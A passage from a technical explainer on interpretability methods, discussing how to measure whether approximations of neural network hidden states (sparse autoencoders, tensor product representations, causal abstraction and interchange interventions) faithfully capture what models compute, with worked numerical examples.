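In the two-coordinate example, z-scoring gives both coordinates a variance of 1, so each approximation has an R² of 0.5. This is an improvement, but the useful and useless approximations still get the same score. Z-scoring also helps only when the unimportant variation lies along single coordinates. If the network instead stores the two original numbers, a and b, as a + b and a − b, both coordinates have a variance of 101, so z-scoring scales them equally and leaves R² unchanged. An approximation that reproduces a and ignores b again gets an R² of 0.99,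 and the network using it again does no better than guessing.

### Comparing outputs

Measures based on outputs avoid this problem because they count an error only if later layers react to it. For language models, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's usual next-token probabilities p and the probabilities q that it gives when it runs on the approximation:

KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p × log(p/q)

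The KL divergence between the model's original token probabilities and those produced with the approximation is 0 if the two sets are identical. It measures the difference across the whole distribution, so it may not reflect whether the most likely token has changed. If the approximation changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the most likely token changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If it changes them from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.70 and 0.30, the most likely token stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.31.

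Researchers also use the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −log(probability) for the token that comes next in a text. Unlike the KL divergence, it compares the approximated model's predictions with the text rather than with the original model's predictions. Suppose a sentence continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. The original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, and the approximation reverses the two. The average loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.83.

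*Loss recovered* puts the loss on a scale from 0 to 1:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_approximated) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_removed is the loss when the researcher deletes the hidden state, usually by setting it to zero. Deleting it raises the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 12 with the hidden state removed and 3.5 with the approximation, the loss recovered is 94%. Yet the increase of 0.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token only about 61% of the probability it gave before.

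Substitution accuracy is stricter in one way, since the network has to produce the full correct output. But it doesn't measure the network's confidence, and the result depends on how the researcher runs the test. Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks output six numbers one at a time. In one version, the network receives the correct previous number at each step, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. In the other, it continues from its own output and has to get the whole sequence right. For one network that copies sequences, accuracy is 99.98% in the first version and 99.90% in the second. The gap would grow with longer outputs or a poorer approximation.

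### Causal abstraction

All of these measures replace the whole hidden state. A different method, *causal abstraction*, tests whether one part of the hidden state plays the role that an explanation assigns to it. Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts applied it to neural networks in 2021. The researcher writes down a simple procedure with named intermediate steps and proposes which part of the hidden state corresponds to each step. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

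Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed procedure first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. To test whether the network follows this procedure, the researcher takes two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (7, 5, 4). For the second input, S is 12. Running the procedure on the first input with S set to 12 gives 12 + 3 = 15. The researcher does the same in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold S from the run on (7, 5, 4) into the run on (1, 2, 3). This is called an *interchange intervention*.

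If the network outputs 15, the test succeeds. An output of 6 would mean that the copied part had no effect, and 16 would mean that it carried the whole second input. If the network had instead stored b + c there, the output would be 1 + 9 = 10. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the procedure's:

accuracy = matching outputs / pairs of inputs tested

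The swapped part comes from a real run, so it includes anything else the network stores there. A high score therefore doesn't show that a formula, such as a TPR, could produce that part. The test also covers only the steps the researcher chose to write down. And the researcher has to choose which part of the hidden state to swap, so the score can be misleading if the search for that part is too flexible.

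### When R² and behaviour disagree

Trained networks show a milder form of the mismatch in the two-coordinate example. Zhang and McCoy's 99.97% substitution accuracy at an average R² of 0.9385 came from six recurrent networks:

| Network | Task | R² | Whole sequences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Copy | 0.985 | 100% |
| Simple recurrent network | Reverse | 0.833 | 100% |
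| LSTM | Copy | 0.975 | 100% |
| LSTM | Reverse | 0.972 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Copy | 0.934 | 99.90% |
| GRU | Reverse | 0.931 | 99.96% |

The fit with the lowest R², 0.83, made no mistakes, even though it missed about a sixth of the variation in that network's hidden states. An R² of 0.83 can therefore be good enough for the decoder to work correctly. All six scores are too close to 100% to show which approximation is best.

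An R² of 0.9 can also overstate how well an approximation preserves a model's behaviour. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that the R² of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a model's middle layers can rise with the size of the model even as the SAEs preserve its behaviour less well, and attributes this to the growing variance of the hidden states. For example, if the squared error doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance grows from 100 to 400, R² rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The log doesn't claim a general scaling law, but it recommends judging SAEs mainly by their effect on the model's loss.

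Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, deliberately gave up some explained variance and got better behaviour in return. A transformer's layers add to a running total, so much of a later hidden state is simply a copy or a slight transformation of an earlier one. SAEs trained separately on each layer keep relearning that shared content. A *residualised* SAE first predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one and then learns only what the prediction misses:

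r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The researchers fit the matrix A and the vector c in advance. To rebuild a later hidden state, they apply A and c to the rebuilt earlier hidden state and add the SAE's reconstruction of r.

Poduval and colleagues tested this on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs that used between 40 and 320 features at a time. Ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90% of the variance, and residualised ones explained 78 to 86%. They then replaced all four layers at once. When every SAE received hidden states from an unmodified run, the residualised SAEs gave the lower loss at every setting. With 320 features, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model.

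Making all the replacements in a single run is harder, because each later SAE receives a hidden state that the earlier replacements have already distorted. Ordinary SAEs did better here with few features, and residualised ones did better with 160 or 320. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, residualised SAEs gave the lower loss under both procedures, whatever the spacing between the replaced layers. Replacing between four and seven layers in a single run raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

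Even the better result is poor in absolute terms, since a loss increase of 0.74 means that the model typically gives the correct token less than half its former probability. The comparison also favours residualised SAEs, because their reconstruction of a later layer can use features chosen at earlier layers as well as that layer's own. This makes their lower R² more surprising, but some of the improvement in loss may come from the extra features rather than from a better choice of what to represent.

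For ordinary SAEs, especially those with few features, the damage from replacing all four Pythia layers was far from the sum of the damage from replacing each alone, so single-layer results were a poor guide to replacing several layers. For residualised SAEs with at least 80 features, the damage was much closer to the sum. In Pythia, properties of a text could be identified more accurately from five residualised features than from five ordinary ones (87.9% against 84.9% in the 40-feature SAEs), but ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing an unwanted association without damaging useful information.

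### Right answers and faithful mistakes

Substitution accuracy in the DISCOVER experiments measures how often the network gives the correct answer, not how often it gives the same answer as before the substitution. The distinction hardly matters for the small networks that manipulate letters, because they are nearly always right. It matters more for GPT-OSS, which got only 76% of syllogisms right with its own hidden states.

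Even if the approximations also scored 76% on syllogisms, GPT-OSS might not give the same answers with them as with its own hidden states. Out of 100 syllogisms, it could get 24 wrong with its hidden states and a different 24 wrong with the approximations, so the two sets of answers would agree on only 52. When both versions score 96% on a task, they must agree on at least 92% of the answers, so the possibility of equal scores hiding different answers matters mainly for syllogisms and the reconstruction of complex sentences.

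A worse approximation of the network can also score higher. A copy that reproduced all of GPT-OSS's mistakes would score 76%, while one that corrected them all would score 100%. An approximation can correct mistakes because the researchers build it from their own correct analysis of the text. For example, the TPR would attach an adjective to the right noun even if GPT-OSS attached it to the wrong one.

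Comparing the answers one by one would settle this and help locate the source of the mistakes. If GPT-OSS still failed on the same syllogisms when given a correct encoding of the premises, the mistakes would have to arise later, as it works out the conclusion. If it began to get those syllogisms right, the mistakes would come from its own encoding. In their first paper on the method, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues did measure agreement, by checking whether classifiers gave the same answers for real and approximated sentence vectors.

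### An approximation that beats the original

The reconstruction network recovered complex sentences more accurately from TPR approximations of the period's hidden state than from the real hidden states. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it recovered 96% of the sentences exactly from the approximations and 71% from the real hidden states, even though McCoy and colleagues had trained it only on the real ones.

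McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the hidden states. In their account, the reconstruction network learns to rely on a symbolic structure, and the leftover is only noise that sometimes makes the network decode that structure incorrectly. The TPR leaves this noise out.

The noise could be quite small. The network has to get every word right, and a sentence such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" has twelve. If mistakes on different words were independent, a network with 97.2% accuracy per word would get 71% of twelve-word sentences entirely right, and one with 99.7% would get 96%.

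Another possible explanation is that the TPR supplies information that some hidden states lack. The TPR receives the actual words of the sentence, including any that the model failed to record at the period. Suppose the hidden state contains v, the vector for "polite" in second place, in 70% of the sentences where the word occurs there, and no trace of it in the other 30%. The TPR has to use the same vector every time, and the one that minimises the squared error is the average, 0.7v. If the reconstruction network writes "polite" whenever it finds more than 0.5v, it will succeed on 70% of the real hidden states and on all of the approximations. The real hidden states in this example contain no noise, so the approximations do better only because they fill in missing words.

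A tensor product representation (TPR) can fit the target model well and still contain information that the model lacks. For example, bidirectional roles, which mark each item's position from both ends, also fit a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues' main reason for treating the leftover error as noise is that the reconstruction network learned to read the structure from real hidden states, so the structure must be there in some form. This shows that the structure is present often enough to be worth learning, but not that it is present in the sentences where the network failed.

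A further experiment could distinguish the two explanations by adding the leftover from one sentence to the approximation for an unrelated sentence. If the leftover is noise unrelated to the words, one sentence's noise should do as much harm as another's, and accuracy should fall back to about 71%. If words are missing, the leftover for a sentence that lacks "polite" contains −0.7v, which cancels that word in the sentence's own approximation but does no harm to a sentence without it, so accuracy should stay close to 96%. Both explanations could well be partly true, with some words faint and others gone.

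Either way, the result concerns a separately trained network. When GPT-OSS itself ran on approximations, without the leftover, its accuracy fell by an average of at most 2.36 percentage points on any of the six tasks, so the leftover contained little that the model needed to answer correctly. But the researchers chose both the tasks and the roles, and made sure that the roles covered everything the correct answer depends on.

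### Errors that do more harm than their size suggests

For ordinary text, nobody can choose the relevant roles in advance, and SAEs leave part of every hidden state unexplained. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether that part matters. Gurnee replaced the hidden state with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared the effects on the next-token probabilities. The two replacements score equally well on MSE and R², but the SAE's reconstruction changed the output more at every layer, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large. SAEs tend to understate the strength of features, but this did not explain the difference.

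So the SAE's errors, unlike random noise, fall disproportionately in directions that later layers respond to. It is less clear that they are unusually harmful, because random errors mostly miss those directions. If a hidden state has 1,000 dimensions and later layers respond to only 10, a random error has on average just 1% of its squared length in those 10. Almost any error related to what the hidden state represents would do more damage. Later in 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim compared SAE errors in GPT-2 with random errors that follow the natural variation of hidden states, and found that the SAE errors no longer stood out as abnormally harmful. This weakens the case for calling the errors "pathological", but they still change the output.

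Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark examined what these errors contain in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). "Dark matter" is their name for the part of the hidden state that SAEs fail to explain. Making the dictionary larger reduces the error, but the trend they fitted levels off at a constant above zero:

error ≈ constant + a × (dictionary size)^(−b)

Larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. If this trend continues, a bigger dictionary alone will not remove the leftover error.

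Their main finding was that a linear formula applied to the hidden state can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. A feature missing from the SAE would produce this kind of error. Suppose a hidden state is 3u + 2v, where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the SAE has learned only u. The error is then 2v, the part of the hidden state that lies along v, and it contains information the SAE failed to capture. Projecting a vector onto v is a linear operation, so a linear formula can predict this error perfectly.

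The other half of the error is harder to explain. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark suggest that some of it is "introduced error", which the SAE creates when it selects and weights its features and which therefore doesn't reflect what the network represents. As they expected, this nonlinear part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and new SAEs trained on it did worse. But *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that it accounts for a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss. So the loss rises because the SAE misses information and, apparently, because it adds distortions.

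Anthropic's method of *circuit tracing*, which Emmanuel Ameisen and others described in 2025, handles the leftover by keeping it. The method replaces the output of each MLP with a sum of learned features and then draws a graph of how the features affect one another and the model's answer. At every layer and token, it also adds an error term equal to whatever the features fail to reproduce:

real MLP output = sum of features + error term

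With the error terms included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because any features would match once the difference was added back. In the graph, arrows lead out of an error term but never into it, because the method doesn't explain where the error came from. The outgoing arrows show how much of an answer depends on something unexplained.

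### The leftover changes after an edit

An error term recorded on one prompt is correct only for that prompt, and the real leftover may change if a researcher changes a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how much this matters for top-k SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features. The main tests used two SAEs, one for each of two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE selects 16 of its 32,768 features, and the two leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained.

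The selection rule makes the boundary between features and leftover unstable. Suppose the feature in 16th place has a strength of 0.50 and the one in 17th place has 0.49. The SAE includes the first in its reconstruction and leaves the second in the leftover. If an edit at an earlier layer lowers the first to 0.48, they swap places. The hidden state has barely changed, but the reconstruction has lost one feature's contribution and gained another's at a strength of 0.49. The leftover changes by almost the same amount as the reconstruction, in the opposite direction.

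Li found that removing one feature at the earlier layer changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases across five pairs of public SAEs. The features that entered or left the selection typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the hidden state actually changed, and a matching change in the leftover cancelled the excess. In a pair of SAEs without a top-k rule, where features fade in from zero instead of jumping, the ratio was only 0.045.

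Li then tested what happens if a researcher ignores the change in the leftover. The task was to predict how removing a feature would alter the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "is" over "are". One method of prediction kept the original selection of features. The other worked out which features would enter and leave, and was much better at predicting the features' new strengths, with a median error of 0.12 instead of 0.74, where predicting no change at all scores 1. Li put each method's predicted features into the model while keeping the leftover from before the edit:

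| Prediction | Average error in the verb preference |
|---|---|
| Original selection of features | 0.146 |
| Updated selection of features | 0.285 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |

The method with the more accurate feature predictions was worse at predicting the output, and did worse even than assuming that the edit had no effect. It correctly added the features that entered the selection, but the old leftover already contained them, so the model in effect received them twice.

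The same problem appeared when Li predicted the effect of an edit two layers later. When Li passed only the predicted change in the features through the middle layer, the two methods gave errors of 0.88 and 1.00. Passing the predicted change in the whole hidden state, including the leftover, gave an error of 0.05.

The verb agreement test covers one task in a small model, and the effect depends heavily on the top-k rule. TPRs have no such rule, so their leftovers can't change for this reason. Still, Li's experiment shows that a leftover can contain a lot of information the network uses, because the approximation had no room for it. It also shows that researchers can't assume the leftover stays the same when they edit a hidden state. A TPR edit makes this assumption when it carries the old sentence's leftover over to the new one.

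## Whether a good fit shows the structure is there

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any set of vectors, even ones that lack the structure it describes. McCoy and colleagues showed that this applies to their own method, DISCOVER. They ran it on two networks whose encoders they had designed, so they knew in advance how the vectors were built.

Both networks copy lists of letters. The first network's encoder is a tensor product representation (TPR). The second network's encoder has a separate random vector for each pairing of a letter with a position and adds up the vectors for the pairs in the list, so A in first place has no more in common with A in second place than with Q in fifth. Because training might have pushed these vectors into a regular pattern, the researchers left both encoders at their random starting values and trained only the decoders. All ten copies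 of each network scored above 99%.

DISCOVER fitted both networks well, so a high substitution accuracy doesn't show that a network builds its vectors from reusable parts. A TPR with enough dimensions can give every pair an unrelated vector, a problem that also affected Zhang and McCoy's fits to short sentences.

The researchers left some pairs out of the fitting. On lists containing those pairs, the approximation of the first network still worked, but the approximation of the second failed completely.

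### Withholding pairs

The earlier two-letter code, with A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3, shows why. In first place, A contributes [1, 0] and C contributes [3, 0]. Suppose the fitting never includes C in second place. Since C contributes three times as much as A in first place, and A contributes [0, 1] in second place, C must contribute [0, 3] there. If every pair of letter and place had its own random vector, C in second place could contribute anything, such as [−4, 7], and data about other pairs would not reveal it.

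McCoy and colleagues turned this into a test for trained networks. The target network trains on every combination as usual, and they leave out pairs only when fitting the TPR. The test therefore checks how the network's vectors are built, not whether the network can handle a new combination, such as "hedgehog" as an object. For the letter tasks, they withheld A from first place, B from second and so on up to F in sixth, and did the same for the matching positions counted from the right.

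They also worked out how well an approximation could do if the network's pairs had nothing in common. Take the list A M C D Q W, in which A, C and D are in withheld positions. The approximation can place M, Q and W, which it has met in those positions. Assume, generously, that it also captures which three letters are left over but not where they go. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to put three letters into three empty places, and only one is right, so guessing succeeds a sixth of the time. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!:

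| Withheld pairs (n) | Possible orders (n!) | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.04 |

A list with one withheld pair can't provide evidence of shared parts, because only one place is left for the last letter. Lists with three or four withheld pairs are much more informative.

On the letter tasks, eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task averaged well above the baseline on lists with more withheld pairs, though some results varied widely between copies. The exception was the standard transformer on interleaving. Its approximation scored 100% on the validation lists, which tested B and E, but did poorly on the final test lists, which tested A, C, D and F. So the outcome can depend on which letters the researchers withhold.

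The language model tests used the hidden state at the period after five-word lists and after two-clause sentences. All seven models were well above the baseline for both at the middle layer, but some were at or below it at the first layer.

GPT-OSS passed five of its six tasks and failed arithmetic. On validation problems with two withheld pairs, the approximation gave the right answer 43% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. The true baseline is probably higher, because each problem multiplies two of its three numbers and adds the third, and swapping the two multiplied numbers doesn't change the answer. If the withheld numbers are equally likely to be any two of the three, guessing their order would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

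This failure could mean that GPT-OSS has a separate vector for each digit in each place, or that the TPR had too little data. There are only ten digits, and the researchers withheld three from each place, so the TPR had seven examples to learn how a place affects a digit. For lists, it had 280 of the 300 nouns in each position.

### The penalty behind the result

When fitting TPRs for this test, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty (a *regularisation* term) to the usual squared error:

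loss = squared error + λ × (size of filler vectors) + λ × (size of role vectors)

The size of the filler vectors is a sum with one term for each position in the vectors. Each term comes from squaring every filler's number at that position, adding the squares and taking the square root. The same calculation gives the size of the role vectors.

Suppose there are two fillers, A and B. If A is [3, 0] and B is [4, 0], the first dimension gives √(9 + 16) = 5 and the second gives 0, for a total of 5. If A is [3, 0] and B is [0, 4], the total is 3 + 4 = 7. The sum of the squared numbers is 25 in both cases, but this penalty is lower when the fillers share a dimension and leave the other unused. Sharing also makes prediction possible. B is always 4/3 of A in the first case, so A's contribution in a given position determines B's, whereas B's contribution can't be predicted from A's in the second case.

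The penalty made little difference for some networks and was decisive for others. These are validation results:

| Network and task | Withheld pairs | Baseline | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
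| Gemma-3, period | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1, period | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2, period | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

McCoy and colleagues label the last three rows as sentences, but their description of the method indicates these were five-word lists. The approximations scored 100% on GPT-OSS's three language tasks even without the penalty.

Adding the penalty raises the language model results from nothing to nearly 90%, and this doesn't seem to be an artefact of the fitting. The researchers chose λ, the weight of the penalty, to maximise accuracy on withheld pairs, but they ran the final tests on different withheld pairs. They also chose λ using lists from only three of the models, and the same value worked for the other four and for sentences. And a preference for fewer dimensions can't predict a vector that is unrelated to all the others. The approximation of the network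 with random vectors did fail, even though the researchers fitted it in the same way.

The dependence on the penalty does make a good fit to the pairs included in the fitting weaker evidence of reusable parts. A TPR with shared parts and one with separate vectors can fit those pairs equally well, and without the penalty, the fitting evidently produced something close to separate vectors for the language models' lists. The main DISCOVER experiments minimised squared error alone, so their high scores for lists show that the vectors at the period contain the words and their order. The withheld pairs are needed to show that the vectors also have reusable parts.

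It also makes the disagreement between TPRs and atomic units partly a question of quantity. A TPR with enough dimensions is the same as a table of separate vectors, so what matters is how few dimensions the fillers and roles need. Counting the dimensions still in use after the penalty would be one way to measure how much the pairs share.

### What a successful fit leaves open

A TPR that passes this test can still contain distinctions that the network does not make. For example, bidirectional roles can fit a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues suggest simplifying a successful TPR until removing anything more would harm its accuracy. They did not do this, because they wanted to know whether some TPR fits, not which one is simplest. They also used one set of roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, so a TPR could fit an early layer that encodes only some of those roles.

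Nor can this test separate the tensor product from its main rivals, which DISCOVER fits equally well. Holographic reduced representations show why. They combine two vectors by *circular convolution*. With *cats* as [2, 1] and *subject* as [1, 3], this gives

[2 × 1 + 1 × 3, 2 × 3 + 1 × 1] = [5, 7]

The tensor product of the same vectors is the grid with rows [2, 6] and [1, 3]. Adding along its diagonals gives the same two numbers, 2 + 3 = 5 and 6 + 1 = 7, and the matrix W can do this addition. DISCOVER would also fit the scheme in which each position has its own fixed matrix.

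Several results count against another objection to comparing role schemes, that a scheme with more roles might fit better just because it has more adjustable vectors. In the letter tasks, the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes each have six roles, yet their accuracy often differs greatly. Wickelroles do worse than bidirectional roles despite being far more numerous, although this comparison is not entirely fair, because Wickelroles can't distinguish some lists, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A. In GPT-OSS, the best task-specific scheme for syllogisms had 1,772 roles and beat a plain positional scheme with 1,956. For code, a scheme with 99 roles did slightly better than one with 1,329.

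However, on the other five GPT-OSS tasks, the best-fitting scheme had more roles than the closest-fitting scheme based on plain positions. On the three language tasks it also fit only slightly better, so those fits alone are weak evidence that the model follows grammar rather than word order.

### When the map can be anything

Causal abstraction faces the same objection in a more general form. To test an explanation with interchange interventions, which swap part of a hidden state between two inputs, a researcher has to decide which part corresponds to each step of the explanation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and others, learns this from data. It looks for a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the hidden state so that each step has its own coordinates:

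1. The researcher decides how many coordinates each step gets.
2. The network runs on two inputs, and the map rewrites both hidden states.
3. The researcher copies the coordinates for one step from the second input to the first, undoes the map and lets the network finish.
4. Training adjusts the map, but not the network, until the network's outputs match those that the explanation predicts.

For the network that adds three numbers, the proposed procedure first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Suppose the network's hidden state is [S + c, S − c] and its output is the first of these numbers. The hidden state is [6, 0] for (1, 2, 3) and [16, 8] for (7, 5, 4). Copying the first number from the second input to the first gives an output of 16, but the procedure would give 12 + 3 = 15. If the map replaces the two numbers with half their sum and half their difference, which are S and c, the hidden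 states become [3, 3] and [12, 4]. Copying S from the second input to the first then gives [12, 3], and undoing the map gives [15, 9], so the network outputs 15. Apart from scale and sign, this map is a 45-degree rotation. The original version of DAS allowed only rotations, which are linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network if the map may be an arbitrary reversible function and five assumptions hold:

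- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so no two inputs share a hidden state.
- At every layer, there is some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps of this kind. It holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can assign to that state whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the reverse map can turn the new combination of values into a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer. The network only needs to be able to produce the outputs, because the map can carry out the algorithm's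 computation.

In practice, a network can match the algorithm without being able to solve the task. The researchers used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records the order in which the two names recur. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in Pythia language models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Scores with linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

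The obvious response, allowing only linear maps, could miss nonlinear codes that networks may also use, such as storing the order of a sequence by size. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general rule for how complex a map may be.

DISCOVER is less exposed to this problem because it fits a fixed, simple formula to the hidden states and never trains on the outputs of edited runs. It can't search for whatever change would produce the desired answer. The roles could still make the fit too flexible, because a TPR could assign any vector to any sentence if every sentence had its own set of roles. The withheld pairs guard against this too, since such roles would give no basis for predicting a new sentence.

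### Whether linear maps are safe

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before modern neural networks. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states. Critics replied that almost any object would then run almost any program, given enough freedom to choose the mapping. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond by requiring the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. They accept that this still leaves open which mappings to allow, and argue that the question is best approached through generalisation and prediction.

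There is some evidence that linear comparisons of hidden states can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all with at least 96% accuracy. They then used linear comparisons of hidden states to score how hard it was to tell two algorithms' networks apart, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

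Yet DAS can find a false match even with a linear map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an absurd grammar rule that a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are". Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" only if this second number is positive. "The man" is [−3, −1] and "the woman" is [3, −1], so the model correctly writes "is" for both.

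Suppose we now swap the part of the hidden state that lies along the diagonal [1, 1]. This part is the average of the two numbers, which is −2 for the man and 1 for the woman. Moving the woman's value into the man's hidden state adds 3 to both numbers and gives [0, 2], so the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives [0, −4], so the model writes "is". Both results agree with the absurd rule, though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. The diagonal combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. The researchers call this combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can create one whenever two such directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

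This rule is implausible, since the model breaks it on every ordinary sentence about a woman. The researchers also tested a plausible explanation, that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, replacing the stored value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a value using rotations alone, but the swaps worked when they also allowed a linear map on two of the rotated dimensions.

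But the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The dimensions could hardly have been essential, then, even though swapping them controlled the answer. The model may still have used them, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

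### Testing the tests

One way to find out which measures to trust is to test them on systems whose correct explanation is already known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten simulated systems, and for each it also includes versions in which the explanation no longer matches the system. It tests more than thirty measures, including R², the Kullback–Leibler divergence and probe accuracy, to see whether they can tell the valid explanations from the invalid ones.

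Only causal measures were reliable, and only if they also tested the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the adding network also adds a third hidden number to its output, but this number happens to be 0 for every test input. An explanation that includes only S and c would pass every swap. Setting the third number to 5 would expose the omission. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't include this check and measures only the final output, so Méloux and colleagues conclude that even a perfect score does not show that an explanation is valid.

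Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, averages the mismatch between system and explanation over many interventions, including interventions on parts the explanation leaves out. It passed every test and could give a stable result after as few as 30 interventions. However, the researchers specified by hand how each system corresponded to its explanation, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the measure would detect a false match found by a flexible search.

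A TPR approximation leaves out part of the original representation. Running GPT-OSS on the approximations tested what happens without this leftover part, but a fuller test would also replace it with leftovers from unrelated problems.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

An approximation can also match a network closely on the kind of input used to fit it but fail on other kinds. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on nested brackets and on computer code, then simplified the hidden states by keeping only a few dimensions or by sorting them into clusters. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data, but less so on inputs that differed systematically from it, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes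 only the simplified version did.

The nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues had the same weakness. They worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, but a map trained on one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way the network records their order.

Withheld pairs test the same kind of generalisation for TPRs. Most of the approximations pass, but only for new combinations of familiar words and positions. McCoy and colleagues also used rigid templates for the inputs, except in the letter tasks. For example, every sentence in the passivization test had six nouns in the same arrangement of prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

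They had good reason to do this, because if they had withheld *doctor* as a subject but allowed it in another role at the same place in the sentence, word order could have revealed the answer in a network that partly tracks it. As a result, none of these tests includes a sentence structure that was missing from the fitting. A new structure can introduce new roles, and a fitted TPR has no vectors for them.

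## What happens when the approximation is used to edit a network

A tensor product representation (TPR) can predict the vectors for withheld pairs even if the network never uses the parts of those vectors separately. Editing directly tests whether the network does use them separately. If it does, changing one part of a hidden state should change the output to match and leave everything else the same.

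### Constituent surgery

The edit that moved *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer is an example of what Soulos and colleagues call *constituent surgery*. The researcher subtracts the fitted vector for one filler-role pair from a real hidden state and adds the vector for another. Researchers fit the TPR only to unedited hidden states, so they never train it to make such edits work.

McCoy and colleagues first edited the small networks that copy, reverse or interleave letters. In 1,000 test edits, the perceptron, the GRU and the bottleneck transformer produced exactly the right output almost every time. They left out the standard transformer because each of its vectors seems to hold only one letter, so an edit would have overwritten the whole vector.

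They then edited the hidden state at the period token in seven language models to replace one noun in a five-word list or a two-clause sentence. The edits succeeded nearly as often as the reconstruction network correctly read the unedited hidden states. Here too, a separately trained network, rather than the language models themselves, read the hidden states.

### Changing a word in GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS is harder to edit because many of its vectors can contain traces of the same word. Suppose the task is to put "The spy helped the poet." into the passive, and the edit should change *spy* to *astronaut*. In the role scheme that fits best, *spy* has a different role in each vector that contains it, so each vector needs its own edit:

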